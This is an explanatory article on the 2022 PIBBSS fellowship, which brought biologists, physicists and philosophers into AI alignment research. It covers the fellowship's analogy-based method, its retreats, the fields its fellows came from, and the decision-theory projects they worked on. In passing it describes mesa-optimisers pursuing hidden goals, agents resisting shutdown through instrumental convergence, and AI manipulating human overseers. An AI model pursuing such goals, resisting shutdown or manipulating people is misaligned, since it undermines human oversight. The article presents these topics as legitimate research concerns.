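# The 2022 PIBBSS Summer Research Fellowship

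## Why bring biologists, physicists and philosophers into AI alignment?

The PIBBSS Summer Research Fellowship pays researchers from fields such as neuroscience, biology, physics and philosophy to spend a few months on a problem in AI alignment. It first ran from June to September 2022, when 20 fellows worked with 14 mentors who were already alignment researchers. PIBBSS, the organisation that still runs the programme, stands for "Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems". It held its latest summer round in London in 2026, planned a first winter round in Cape Town from that November, and has more than 73 alumni.

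AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. Even simple systems can fail to do this. A December 2022 Quanta Magazine article mentions a machine that met its stated objectives by always driving backward. Alignment researchers worry that the same kind of mismatch in far more capable systems could threaten human existence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought that view to a wide audience.

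Adam Shimi, an independent alignment researcher, introduced the fellowship and made the public case for it on 18 December 2021, in a post on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion sites that alignment researchers use heavily. Shimi was not an organiser, and credits the ideas and arguments to Nora Ammann and a colleague known as TJ (particlemania on the forums), who ran the 2022 fellowship, according to a PIBBSS job advertisement from September 2022. The post is therefore best read as the organisers' own pitch, with examples they chose to support it.

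### The argument from analogy

Shimi starts with a book by the zoologist Arik Kershenbaum about what life on other planets might be like. Kershenbaum has no specimens to examine, but argues that evolution constrains what organisms do more tightly than what they look like, because function depends less on the details of the environment. It is therefore better to ask how aliens would behave than what they would look like.

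In 2021, the AI systems that most worried alignment researchers did not exist, so researchers could not build one and see where it broke, as an engineer would with a new design. Shimi writes that they could instead reason from first principles, or study things that already behave in complex or intelligent ways, such as brains, evolving populations, languages and institutions. Like the systems AI developers are trying to build, these adapt, learn, pursue goals, withstand disturbance, divide into modules and sometimes change abruptly. Most of the argument depends on the assumption that a shared property has the same cause in both kinds of system. If it does, what a biologist knows about that property in living things should also hold in AI.

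Alignment researchers were already using such analogies, and Shimi's clearest example is *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors. Training a neural network is a kind of search, in which an algorithm keeps adjusting the model until it scores well on some objective. Hubinger and his co-authors worried that this search might produce a model that is itself an optimiser (a "mesa-optimiser"), with a goal different from the one used in training. Evolution, for example, searched over genomes with the spread of genes as its objective, and it produced humans, who also search and plan, but mostly for other things. The usual example is people who use contraception.

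This shows that a search process can produce optimisers with goals of their own, because it has happened at least once. It is much weaker evidence about how often machine learning will do the same. Natural selection acts on genomes, which build brains, which then learn over a lifetime. Training adjusts the network's own weights directly, and engineers can change the objective halfway through. (Hubinger was also well placed to judge the fellowship's premise: Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, in *December 2021*, list him as the evaluator of the Long-Term Future Fund's grant to PIBBSS.)

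Some readers doubted that knowledge would flow from other fields into alignment, as the organisers wanted. One commenter liked the comparison between alignment and democracy, in which politicians who chase the approval of ill-informed voters resemble AI systems that only appear aligned. But the commenter expected alignment research to help government design more than the reverse, since experiments are easier with AI. Another replied that the comparison had already produced ideas for safety mechanisms, and pointed to their own paper.

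Why should a property of brains or rainforests have the same cause in a machine? Shimi has little on this. Ammann took it up on 23 August 2022, with the fellowship under way, in a post that LessWrong's *PIBBSS* page lists as "AI alignment as 'navigating the space of intelligent behaviour'". She asks the reader to imagine a space that contains every possible form of intelligent behaviour, most of it unexplored, and describes three ways of mapping it:

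- *Tinkering* means experimenting on current machine-learning systems, in the hope that the findings carry over to more advanced ones.
- *Idealisation* means working out how a perfectly rational agent would behave, using decision theory and similar tools. The difficulty is tying the results to anything observable.
- *Intelligence-in-the-wild* means studying intelligent behaviour where it already occurs in nature and society. PIBBSS exists to encourage this approach, which Ammann thought rarer in alignment than the other two.

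Shimi's premise becomes more modest here, since tinkerers do have systems to observe, but their observations may not generalise. The natural systems are also more than analogies. In Ammann's picture, an ant colony and a future AI are two points in one space, so a regularity found in ant colonies, brains and markets is some evidence about the AI too, in a way that a single striking resemblance isn't. *The space of systems and the space of maps*, a later post, argues that because nobody knows where in the space dangerous AI will lie, researchers should look for maps general enough to cover all of it.

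The approach depends on a sort of "realism" about intelligence, which Ammann openly assumes. On this view, intelligence is a real phenomenon with its own principles, not just a label that people attach to unrelated abilities. She doesn't show that this is true. In its 2024 call for fellows, PIBBSS described its approach as "a specific epistemic bet", which seems about right.

### Epistemic translation

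Even if the bet is a good one, a fellowship may not be needed if alignment researchers can just read some ecology themselves. In July 2021, Ammann, posting as nora (2021), wrote about why that is harder than it sounds in *nora's Quick takes*, a running thread on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Ammann splits the work in two. *Domain scanning* is searching other bodies of knowledge (source domains) for ideas or methods relevant to the problem at hand (the target domain). *Epistemic translation* is understanding that material, working out which parts matter for the target problem, and putting them into a form that people in the target field can use. It should give the target field concepts it didn't have before, so swapping one vocabulary for another isn't enough. Ammann gives formalisation as an example of an obstacle. A computer scientist may know that philosophers have a deep literature on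 justice but be unable to use it without a mathematical definition. She thought that hardly anyone was putting resources into producing such definitions.

Ammann wants to bring in other fields because researchers tend not to notice the assumptions of their own. Her example is an economist studying growth, whom she compares to a fish in water. The economist will choose carefully between two kinds of growth model, but both are neoclassical and assume rational, identical agents and markets in equilibrium. Complexity economists dropped those assumptions using ideas from physics and psychology. Unnoticed assumptions are a greater risk in a young field like alignment, which could settle too early on one way of framing its problem. Academic incentives add to the risk, since it is safer for researchers to work on what their colleagues already find interesting.

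According to Shimi, whoever builds the analogy must know both the other field and alignment in detail, spot the concepts that might transfer, think the comparison through far enough to check that it holds, and find out where it breaks. In 2021, alignment researchers had to do all of this themselves. Steve Byrnes, who taught himself neuroscience for his alignment work, had managed it, but Shimi thought most others lacked the time, and so missed good analogies or explored them badly. Experts in the other fields mostly hadn't heard of alignment and had no career reason to learn about it. An alignment researcher and an expert from another field, funded to work together for a summer, might be able to do all of this between them.

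### One proposal worked through

Shimi's post ends with four sample projects. The ecology project, which Shimi credits to the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit, best shows how the method is meant to work.

The tropics hold far more species than colder regions do, and some ecologists explain this by the amount of energy flowing through the ecosystem. The proposal adds that in energy-rich places such as rainforests, many organisms get their energy in relatively simple ways, while energy-poor places have fewer species, several of which are comparatively intelligent generalists at finding food. A plausible mechanism is that an insect can live on one kind of leaf where that leaf is abundant, but where food is scarce, an animal with only one way of getting food starves in a bad season.

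Alignment researchers had been debating whether advanced AI would take the form of general agents or of many specialised services. The question matters to anyone worried about a single powerful agent with the wrong goals. If the ecological pattern carries over, with computing power or money in place of energy, abundance should favour specialised services and scarcity should favour a few general systems.

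The fellow would first check whether the pattern holds in deserts, mountains and seas, then ask whether existing models of energy flow, metabolic rate and biodiversity help to predict how specialised an organism will be, and finally what those models imply about AI. Starting with the biology is sensible because the pattern might fail there, before the fellow gets to AI. Chimpanzees, orangutans and capuchin monkeys are possible counterexamples, since they are all flexible, intelligent foragers that live in tropical forests.

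Even if the pattern survives, the analogy could still fail because models are easier to copy than brains. Each clever animal has to grow and feed its own brain, but a company can train a general model once and then run any number of copies in different niches. Large models do cost more to run than small ones, so some of the ecological pressure remains. Energy is also a single quantity, whereas the proposal pairs it with "economic incentives and/or compute availability", which can change independently of each other. And developers, unlike species, can decide to merge several services into one agent because they expect it to sell.

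In any of these cases the fellow would still learn something. If generalists turned out to lose in rich environments only because brains need so much energy, the fellow would know to measure the resources that generality takes to run in AI. This is why Shimi counts finding where the analogy fails as part of the job.

Another sample proposal, by TJ, concerns robustness in evolution, such as why organisms tolerate mutations. Selection might have favoured tolerance, or tolerant designs might be so common that a random search tends to find one. The answer could matter for training AI systems that stay robust and accept correction. A proposal from sociolinguistics is about what limits the spread of new words and concepts, and how large language models might affect that spread. Patrick Butlin's proposal starts from evidence that reinforcement learning, the standard account of how animals learn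 from reward, does not explain well how people learn from one another's praise and criticism.

### What the organisers expected to go wrong

The post includes a "pre-mortem", a list of three ways the programme could fail, and proposes a solution for two of them.

Shallow analogies between AI and other fields can be useless or confusing. Shimi's example is a class of forecasts, already criticised by the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that use biological quantities to estimate when advanced AI will arrive. The remedy is to pair outside experts with mentors. The expert supplies enough detail to expose a weak comparison, the mentor catches mistakes about AI, and the wider research communities scrutinise what gets through.

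This should catch plain errors about ecology or machine learning. It seems less likely to catch errors in the link between them, because each partner has to trust the other's half and both have spent a summer hoping that the link holds. Outside scrutiny therefore matters a lot, as Ammann recognized in July 2021 when she wrote that interdisciplinary research is only as good as the community's quality control. But the fellowship existed because so few people knew both fields, so qualified reviewers are scarce too.

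There is no quick way to tell a deep analogy from a shallow one, and someone may have to work on an analogy for weeks before its value becomes clear. The organisers responded by having alignment researchers, rather than the fellows, propose the projects, and by using a mentor's willingness to spend time on a project as a proxy for its expected value. Shimi adds that a short programme favours exploration, and that a few successes would make up for many failures.

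Starting from the problem has some merit. When Ammann asked for examples of successful interdisciplinary institutions, David Manheim suggested the RAND Corporation because it works on concrete problems with whatever tools fit. But a mentor's enthusiasm depends on what already looks relevant from inside alignment, so using it as a filter will tend to reject the unfamiliar framings that were the reason for inviting outsiders. The appeal to a few big successes also requires a way to recognise one afterwards, and Shimi doesn't propose any.

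Researchers from different fields might talk past each other, and most projects might go nowhere. Shimi offers hardly any remedy for this, conceding that interdisciplinary research is hard and saying that the fellowship is meant to find out how hard and to solve what problems it can. That is a fair reason to run a pilot, but it gives applicants no particular reason to expect success. In December 2022, PIBBSS published the organisers' reflections on how the summer had gone.

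### The call for applications

Ammann posted a separate call for applications on 18 December, the same day as Shimi's introduction (EA Forum, 2021). The call, PIBBSS's *Announcing the PIBBSS Summer Research Fellowship*, invited researchers from fields including evolutionary biology, neuroscience, legal theory, statistical mechanics and media studies.

The organisers moved the application deadline from 16 to 23 January 2022. The call's title gives the new date, but its text still gives the old one. On 17 January, Gajdova (2022) publicised the extension in *PIBBSS Fellowship* and offered $500 for referring a successful applicant, or $100 if the applicant only reached an interview. PIBBSS said it extended the deadline because it had a spare week before decisions were due, outreach had just picked up and a couple of people had asked for more time. The number and quality of applications so far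 were about what the organisers had expected, but they thought much of the programme's value would depend on who the fellows were. Gajdova expected to interview 20 to 40 people and accept 5 to 15.

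## How was the summer organised, and who took part?

The PIBBSS call lists three partners: Charles University's Center for Theoretical Study in Prague, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative and the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative. It doesn't describe what each contributed. The only funder it acknowledges is the Long-Term Future Fund. Bergal and colleagues put the grant at $305,000, about a seventh of the $2.1 million the fund gave out in that round.

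Hubinger wrote that the fund agreed to fund the fellowship mainly because of the mentors who were keen to take part. He worried that fellows with little background in AI safety might leave the field after the summer, but the fund paid anyway, partly to find out how many would stay.

Each fellow received $3,000 a month. Stipends for 20 people over three months come to at most $180,000, which leaves at least $125,000 of the grant for two residential retreats, travel, accommodation, office space and the organisers' time. In January, Gajdova had expected to accept at most 15 people, whose stipends would have cost no more than $135,000.

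Ammann and TJ describe how the summer ran in *Reflections on the PIBBSS Fellowship 2022*, the retrospective that PIBBSS published that December. They were on the organising team with Anna Gajdova and Cara Selvarajah, and they thank another 30 people by name for helping with parts of the programme.

### The reading group and the Oxford retreat

The projects ran for 12 weeks, from about mid-June to early September. Before that, fellows spent six weeks in a reading group on AI risk, in a format the organisers call "Deep Read". Many of them had read little or nothing on the subject and would otherwise have spent the first weeks of their projects covering basics. The reading group also gave the organisers a draft reading list for people from a mixture of fields.

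The first retreat took place outside Oxford at the beginning of the summer. PIBBSS invited the fellows, the mentors and a couple of guests, and grouped the sessions into four subjects.

The introduction to AI risk included instrumental convergence, the argument that agents with very different final goals would share some intermediate goals, such as gaining resources and not being switched off. Other sessions covered the security mindset, the habit of asking how a system could be made to fail rather than whether it usually works, and "pluralism in risk models", the idea that there are several accounts of how AI could go badly wrong and no need to settle on one. One talk covered "tech company singularities", in which AI makes a company capable of leading almost any industry it chooses to enter.

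A second group of sessions at the retreat was about how alignment researchers can know anything about systems that don't exist yet. These sessions were the closest to the fellowship's own method. Fellows discussed how to tell where an analogy holds and where it fails, and how to keep in mind that whatever they study now is only a proxy for a future AI.

The mathematical sessions began with lectures on information theory and the theory of reinforcement learning, then covered the "telephone theorem", a result by the alignment researcher John Wentworth named after the children's game. The theorem concerns a message passed along a chain, X₀ → X₁ → X₂ and so on, where each step depends only on the one before. A step can lose information about X₀ but can't add any, so I(X₀; Xₙ₊₁) ≤ I(X₀; Xₙ), where I measures how much information one variable carries about another. Since this amount never rises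 and can't drop below zero, it approaches a limit. Far along the chain, each step therefore loses almost no further information about X₀.

Wentworth connects this to the natural abstractions hypothesis. Most detail about a physical system disappears at a distance, leaving a short summary, such as the temperature of a gas in place of the positions of its molecules. The hypothesis is that very different minds will therefore arrive at many of the same summaries. If so, the case for the fellowship is much stronger, because concepts that neuroscientists find in brains would have some chance of appearing in AI systems too. The theorem doesn't establish the hypothesis, because it shows that some information lasts but leaves open whether a given mind will learn it.

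The remaining sessions surveyed the research itself. One compared AI systems that are goal-directed to different degrees. Another presented a research map that Ammann and TJ had put together from conversations with mentors about their interdisciplinary interests. It has six clusters:

- understanding and interpreting minds
- safe interfaces to human preferences
- how people produce knowledge and reflect on it
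- social and economic coordination
- evolutionary selection
- information and goals in autonomous behaviour

The map started from the mentors' interests, which fits the organisers' decision to let alignment researchers propose the projects. The teaching covered current machine learning less thoroughly, and the organisers planned to add material in the next round on its algorithms and on how to interpret trained models.

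### The project weeks

Fellows could work from anywhere, and PIBBSS expected them to work full-time, with some exceptions. The 20 fellows had about 18 projects between them, so most worked individually with a mentor. The organisers held weekly check-ins, optional co-working sessions and occasional social events. They also helped fellows individually with their research, some more than others.

One team left a public record of how it spent its time. Daniel Herrmann and Josiah, both PhD students in logic and philosophy of science, worked with two alignment researchers, Abram Demski and Ramana Kumar. In the weeks before the summer, the four drew up five possible projects, then posted them online to ask other researchers which looked most promising. *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* describes how they next made a first attempt at all five, to find the main obstacles and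 see whether any approach looked good, before committing themselves. That's a sensible way to start, although it takes up a fair amount of a 12-week programme.

PIBBSS also offered fellows a stay in Prague, where they could work from a shared office, and helped with travel and accommodation costs for this or for visiting a mentor. The stay was optional, although PIBBSS (2023) mentioned "shared office space for the cohort" when it advertised the next round, which sounds as if everybody worked there. In a retrospective on the 2023 round, Ammann and a co-organiser (Nora and Dusan, 2024) list a six-week residency for all fellows among the changes since 2022. In the first year, the organisers planned to bring the whole group together only at the retreats.

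Talks took place roughly every two weeks, and the organisers invited both alignment researchers and people from outside the field. The speakers included Alex Turner, who discussed shard theory, the idea that training may give an AI many separate motivations, each active in certain situations, instead of one overall goal. Simon DeDeo spoke about the theory of explanations. Michael Levin, a biologist, spoke about hierarchical agency in living things, where cells, tissues and whole organisms can each appear to pursue their own goals.

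### The retreat near Prague

The second retreat took place near Prague, a few weeks before the fellowship ended. PIBBSS scheduled it next to the 2022 Human-Aligned AI Summer School, where the organisers gave a talk on the assumptions behind their approach.

The fellows presented updates on their projects and asked for feedback while they still had some time to act on it. Several talks continued subjects from Oxford, including one on why some parts of the alignment problem are hard. In another, the speaker questioned "consequentialist cognition", which means choosing actions by their predicted results, and discussed second-person ethics, which starts from the claims people can make on one another.

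Fellows also practised a technique called double crux on scientific disagreements. Two people who disagree each look for a claim that would change their mind if it turned out to be false, and try to find one they share. They can then argue about that claim instead of the whole question. One of the disagreements was about whether representations play a qualitatively different role in human cognition than in cells. If a cell represents the state it is working towards in something like the way a person does, a growing embryo is evidence about how goals work in general. Researchers can learn much less about AI from the embryo if "goal" is only a convenient description of what the cell does.

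Both retreats included time for unplanned discussion, and people kept returning to a few problems. One was how to explain goal-directed behaviour as a mechanism. Another was how to tell assistance from manipulation, which is hard because an AI meant to satisfy its user can either give the user what they want or change what they want.

The organisers describe no presentations by the whole group other than those in Prague. There was no closing symposium in 2022. Nora and Dusan list the symposium as new in 2023, when they also introduced written reports at the start, middle and end of each project. The symposium gave fellows a wider audience (about 170 people attended) and made many of the projects public.

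### Which fields the fellows came from

The organisers' approximate numbers for each background add up to 20. The table lists them beside the ten example fields from the call.

| Fellows' background | Number | Nearest fields in the call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formal philosophy, philosophy of science | 5 | none |
| Complex systems, network theory, physics, biophysics | 4 | statistical mechanics |
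| Neuroscience, computational cognitive science | 4 | neuroscience, cognitive science |
| Evolutionary biology, genomics, other biology | 3 | evolutionary biology, ecology |
| Economics | 2 | political economy |
| Chemistry | 1 | none |
| Computational social science | 1 | sociology |
| No group in the cohort | 0 | linguistics, legal theory, media studies |

Philosophers were the largest group, although philosophy wasn't among the examples in the call, which also said "and more". Only three fellows came from the social sciences, and their subjects, economics and computational social science, are both relatively mathematical. The cohort had no group from law, linguistics or media studies, and the organisers thought they had done badly at attracting theoretical social scientists.

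Where PIBBSS advertised may have contributed to this. For example, a short version of the call sent to a computational biology mailing list put social biology and evolutionary biology first among the fields PIBBSS wanted. But mentors chose the projects, so a lawyer or a linguist needed a mentor with a question for them. Philosophers and physicists had an advantage because many of them already knew much of the theory that alignment researchers use, such as decision theory and information theory.

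About 12 of the 20 fellows came from the natural and brain sciences, and the mixture of fields was unusual for alignment at the time. But the "social systems" in the organisation's name got little attention from specialists in courts, governments or languages, so the summer tested the fellowship's idea more narrowly than the call had suggested.

PIBBSS asked applicants for graduate-level research experience or the equivalent, but accepted some people with less. Nora and Dusan estimate that the average 2023 fellow, typically a late-stage PhD student or postdoc, had about three more years of research experience than the average 2022 fellow.

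### Who they were

The retrospective doesn't name the fellows or mentors, but refers readers to PIBBSS's website for a list. PIBBSS has since been renamed Principles of Intelligence, and its home page quotes Herrmann, now a philosophy professor at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, on his time as a fellow "back in 2022". The quote also dates his team's posts to 2022, which the four members signed with first names only.

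Two of the surnames come from other sources. PIBBSS's call for the 2024 round lists Abram Demski among the mentors of past fellows, and a user named Ramana Kumar posted under the PIBBSS topic on LessWrong. The match is safe for Demski and likely for Kumar. The same call also names Wentworth, Kulveit and the researcher known as Davidad as mentors, but two rounds had taken place by then, and the call doesn't specify in which round each of them mentored.

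Jan Kirchner was very probably also a fellow in 2022. He credits the programme with helping him move from neuroscience into alignment, but doesn't give a year. Nora and Dusan's complete list of the 2023 projects doesn't include him, and he already worked on OpenAI's alignment team when Offspring Magazine interviewed him for *Neuroscience, AI & OpenAI*, a podcast episode numbered 4-23. If he was a fellow before he took that job, 2022 is the only possible round.

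Counting Kirchner, these pages identify three fellows and two mentors, and leave 17 fellows and 12 mentors unnamed.

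## What did the fellows work on?

Ammann and TJ sort the fellowship's 18 or so projects into six areas. Their numbers are approximate, and they chose not to discuss individual projects in detail.

| Area | Subject | Fellows | Projects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent foundations | What agents, goals and optimisation are | 5 | 4 |
| Alignment of complex systems | How adaptive behaviour arises in systems with many interacting parts | 4 | 3 |
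| Digital minds and brain-inspired alignment | How minds work, and whether artificial ones could matter morally | 2 | 2 |
| Foundations of prosaic alignment | Concepts for aligning AI built with today's machine-learning methods | 5 | 5 |
| Ethics of machine learning | Effects of current AI on knowledge and society | 2 | 2 |
| Experimental and applied prosaic alignment | Building and testing machine-learning systems | 2 | 2 |

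Half the projects were in the first three areas, which all concern the general theory of intelligent systems. Only the last two projects in the table involved much machine-learning engineering. The five projects on prosaic foundations covered topics including interpretability, scaling laws, deception by machines and how an AI could learn what people value. The fellows working on them tried to bring in ideas from cognitive science, evolutionary biology and statistical mechanics. The ethics projects dealt with risks to what people know, trade-offs between values in machine-learning research, and how the contents of a trained model relate to scientific discovery.

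Only one team, the philosophers Herrmann and Josiah with Demski and Kumar, published enough for outsiders to follow its reasoning. The team had drawn up five possible projects before the summer, and its work fits best under agent foundations.

### Inferring an agent's concepts

The team started from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives its slogan as "choose the act with the highest expected utility". An act's expected utility is the average of how much the agent values its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. Nobody can observe these values and probabilities directly, so decision theorists try to recover them from the agent's preferences. A representation theorem states the conditions under which this is possible.

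In the version by the statistician Leonard Savage, a state s is one way the world might be, and an act f assigns an outcome f(s) to every state. Taking an umbrella, for example, is an act whose outcome is being dry but encumbered, whether or not it rains. Savage sets conditions on the agent's preferences over acts. One is that an agent who prefers f to g and g to h must also prefer f to h. Another is that if two acts have the same outcome in some state, their ranking doesn't depend on what that outcome is. When the preferences meet all of Savage's conditions, there is a probability function P and a utility function U such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher value of

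Σ P(s)U(f(s)),

where the sum runs over all the states. The agent doesn't have to calculate anything. Its choices only have to match the ones that the calculation would give.

The theorist has to write down the states and outcomes before asking about preferences, which can cause problems if the agent distinguishes states that the theorist doesn't. Suppose the theorist's states are "rain" and "no rain", but the agent distinguishes drizzle from a downpour and takes an umbrella only when it expects a downpour. The theorist will see the agent sometimes take an umbrella in the rain and sometimes leave it at home, and may wrongly conclude that the agent is inconsistent.

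A second theorem, by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, starts from preferences over propositions instead of acts. It still takes the agent's concepts as given, because the propositions are those concepts. Together they form an algebra, which is a set of propositions that contains every combination of its members by "and", "or" and "not". The team wanted a theorem that would recover the algebra along with the probabilities and utilities.

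They would have needed data that didn't presuppose the answer. One option was observed acts, but someone would then have to define what counts as an act. The team was also willing to use side information, such as the agent's architecture, the process that produced it or the computing power it uses. They left open whether the method should return one best-fitting algebra, a set of acceptable ones or a probability for each. Their practical motive was that an advanced AI might divide up the world in ways that people don't, so its overseers would need a translation. The team's posts don't contain such a theorem.

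### Rational agents that fail

The team's second idea was that an agent can be rational given its beliefs and still fail. Suppose a machine has two levers. Lever A always pays £1. The agent is certain that lever B pays £10 half the time, so it values a pull of B at £5 and keeps pulling it, but B never pays. The agent maximises expected utility perfectly and earns nothing, and it will never change its mind because it attributes every loss to bad luck.

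If the agent starts with a 1% suspicion that B never pays, it still begins with B, which it values at 0.99 × £5 = £4.95. But a loss is twice as likely if B never pays as if B pays half the time, so every loss doubles the odds that B never pays. After nine losses those odds are 512 to 99, so the agent values a pull of B at about £0.81 and switches to A.

The second agent recovers because it gave the truth some probability from the start, which decision theorists call having a "grain of truth". The team asked whether this condition is sufficient and how a real agent could meet it. One strategy is to start with an enormous class of hypotheses, as in Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that considers every computable hypothesis. The other is to start with a few hypotheses and add more in some well-behaved way. Neither strategy helps in a world with traps, where pulling the wrong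 lever once is fatal, so the team also had to decide whether to exclude such worlds.

The remaining three ideas were less developed:

- *Demons.* A system that predicts by combining the forecasts of many programs might come to trust one that forecasts well but has aims of its own. The team asked whether such a "demon" could also exist in a probability distribution that didn't come from combining forecasters, and how anyone would recognise it.
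- *Preferences without a ground truth.* People's preferences are inconsistent and depend on the order in which things happen to them, so there may be no fact about what they want for an AI to discover. Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms had used convention to settle a similar problem, comparing one person's utility with another's. The team thought of treating one changeable person as several people and trying the same method.
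- *Subjective probability.* Herrmann and Josiah believe that probabilities are always somebody's degrees of belief. If they are right, alignment proposals that rely on objective probabilities are in trouble. The team called this its vaguest project and suspected that it belonged outside the fellowship, but the view shaped what they wrote next.

### From utility to prediction

On 5 August, Ramana and colleagues published an attempt at the second idea. They begin by objecting that expected utility theory doesn't predict anything. Even a rock maximises expected utility if its strongest preference is to sit still, or to roll when something bumps it. The theory rules out behaviour only when there is an independent scale of value, such as money. Someone who pays $1 to swap an apple for an orange, then $1 to swap it back, must be irrational, have no utility function over fruit, or not care about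 money.

They therefore adopted a definition of optimisation that excludes rocks, from the alignment researcher Alex Flint. Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move into a small set of target configurations from a much larger set of starting points, its "basin of attraction", even if something disturbs it on the way. A robot hand that solves Rubik's cubes fits this definition, but a rock doesn't, because it stays wherever anyone puts it, so its target set is as large as the whole space. The team hoped to prove that expected utility maximisers form especially robust optimising systems, with large basins and a high tolerance for disturbance. If so, knowing that an agent maximises expected utility and wants a solved cube would be a reason to expect the cube to end up solved.

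To state such a theorem, they had to put probabilities and utilities on Flint's system. They attach both to trajectories, meaning complete histories of the system, because the question "how likely is this configuration?" is really about how likely the system is to pass through it at some time. The answer is the total probability of all the trajectories that do. They then apply Jeffrey's rule for how desirable a proposition p is when it can come true in several mutually exclusive ways p₁, p₂ and so on:

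Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) P(pᵢ | p).

(The post gives the last term as P(p | pᵢ), but this must be a slip, since that always equals 1 when pᵢ is a way for p to be true.) If a quarter of the robot's solutions to the cube take 20 moves and have desirability 10, and the rest take 60 moves and have desirability 2, then solving the cube has desirability 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4. Maximising expected utility means making the most desirable available proposition true.

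Which propositions are available depends on what an act is, and the team couldn't settle on one answer. An agent might choose between propositions at certain moments, or choose the laws by which the system moves, or just be a part of the system, so that fixing its design limits where the system can start. The team didn't prove the theorem they had in mind, which was roughly that an agent with more acts to choose from makes the system a more robust optimiser. It would need some condition on the agent's beliefs, because new options can hurt an agent that is wrong about them. For example, the gambler who is wrongly certain about lever B earns £1 a pull when A is the only lever, but nothing once B is available.

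The comments on the post are mostly about the word "small". Flint's target set has to be small, and Herrmann and Josiah think the natural way to measure its size is by the probability an observer assigns to it. But an observer who knows that a good solver is working on the cube expects it to end up solved, so the target is no longer small by this measure.

One commenter suggested using entropy, since a strong optimiser leaves little to learn from seeing the final state. Herrmann agreed with the intuition but replied that in continuous spaces the usual generalisation of entropy depends on the choice of coordinates and can even be negative. For example, the position of a point that could be anywhere along half a metre has an entropy of −1 bit in metres and about 5.6 bits in centimetres. Using entropy therefore still requires someone to choose how to describe the space, which was the original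 problem.

Another commenter proposed asking how likely the target would be with no agent, or with an agent that acted at random. This seems right for the robot hand, since random turns would almost never solve a cube. Herrmann replied that it can be hard to say in a principled way what the world would be like without the agent. That worry seems stronger for a bacterium or a government than for a machine whose controller an engineer can swap out. If the observer isn't sure whether there is an agent, the probability of the target given that there isn't one is at least well defined, and Herrmann was inclined to think that this might be all that matters. Oddly, a system would then stop counting as an optimiser once the observer was certain that it was one.

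Demski explored a similar oddity on 24 August in *Vingean Agency* (2022), which mentions discussions with the other three members of the PIBBSS group. The name refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about how hard it is to predict anyone smarter than oneself. Suppose Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows and more. He can't predict what she will do, but he can expect it to serve her goals at least as well as the best plan he can think of. He has little use for a separate model of her beliefs, because he doesn't think she is mistaken about anything. If Bob becomes smart enough to calculate Alice's every move, this kind of agency disappears. Representation theorems similarly assume that the theorist already knows every choice the agent would make, including hypothetical ones, so Demski suspected that they miss part of what agency is.

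A reader asked why this was a problem, since density is useful for explaining why a balloon rises even though someone who could track every molecule wouldn't need it. Demski replied that expected utility theory had become disconnected from other notions of optimisation that it ought to connect to, and that leaving out the observer's uncertainty might be the cause. Another reader disputed the claim about beliefs, arguing that if Alice had just invented general relativity, Bob might know that she thinks time is relative but would still have to use Newton's physics for his own predictions. Demski thought Bob could adopt Alice's belief without understanding it, but then came up with a harder case, in which Alice fills a whiteboard with mathematics that Bob can't even divide into statements, and was left unsure.

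### The projects the organisers singled out

Ammann and TJ mention three pieces of research that particularly excited them. One was a dynamical-systems view of goal-directed behaviour and of agency as relative to an observer. Two teams worked on it, and an organiser later thanked one team for posting two updates on the Alignment Forum. These are almost certainly the philosophers' posts, because they are the only project updates by that summer's fellows that stand out in LessWrong's list of PIBBSS posts, and the August one treats an optimiser as a dynamical system seen from somebody's point of view. The other team has no known public output.

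Another project was about how brains shape their own rewards. In reinforcement learning, reward shaping means adding rewards for intermediate steps, so that the learner gets feedback before it reaches the final goal. Curiosity may work like this in animals, by making exploration rewarding before it leads to any food. This matters for alignment because a learner can end up pursuing the intermediate reward for its own sake.

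The third project was about how well people could resist future AI systems that tried to corrupt or manipulate them. Many proposals for keeping AI safe rely on human judgement at some point, so their effectiveness is limited by how well people can resist.

Neither the reward project nor the manipulation project has a known public output. Some teams had sent manuscripts to academic venues or were waiting for their work to mature, so papers may have come out later without mentioning the fellowship.

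### A later paper about goals and beliefs

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) takes up much the same problems as the philosophers did. Its title refers to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that treating something as having beliefs and goals is a stance an observer takes towards it. McGregor, timorl and Virgo thank PIBBSS for financial and technical support but don't mention the 2022 round, so the paper may have come from other PIBBSS work.

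Savage's theorist begins with the agent's preferences, while the theorist described by McGregor and his co-authors has only the system's behaviour, meaning a full account of how it would respond to any series of inputs. The theorist then imagines an environment for the system, which doesn't have to resemble the real one, and a signal that marks success. If the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in the imagined environment, the theorist may say that the system believes it is in that environment and wants to succeed.

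They prove that every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. They also prove that a system's behaviour is the *only* best behaviour for some imagined environment exactly when the system is deterministic. One half of the proof takes any deterministic system and imagines an environment where any departure from what the system does permanently rules out success. This result is a formal version of the philosophers' rock example, and it means that checking whether a system's behaviour is optimal for something isn't enough to identify agents.

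The result is also discouraging for the plan to infer an agent's concepts. In the classical theorems, the probabilities and utilities that fit an agent's preferences differ only in fairly simple ways, but here very different kinds of environment can fit the same behaviour. McGregor and colleagues admit they cannot say which interpretation is best, and suspect that the answer depends on the limits of an agent's memory and other resources. The philosophers' list of side information included two such limits, computing power and architecture.

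The paper's most surprising result is about how the beliefs an observer attributes to an agent change. Suppose an agent's goal is to succeed at least once. On its first step, it has a 90% chance of succeeding and landing in environment X, and otherwise it fails and lands in Y. Its sensors can't tell the two apart. Action A would bring a second success in X, and action B would bring a first success in Y. The agent should choose B, because in X it has already met its goal, whereas an ordinary Bayesian would be 90% confident of being in X and choose A. The observer can therefore describe the agent as updating both on what it senses and on not having succeeded yet, even though it may well have succeeded. The paper calls this "value-laden filtering". It can fail for agents with limited memory, whose best strategy is sometimes to act at random.

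### Artificial life and the planned introduction

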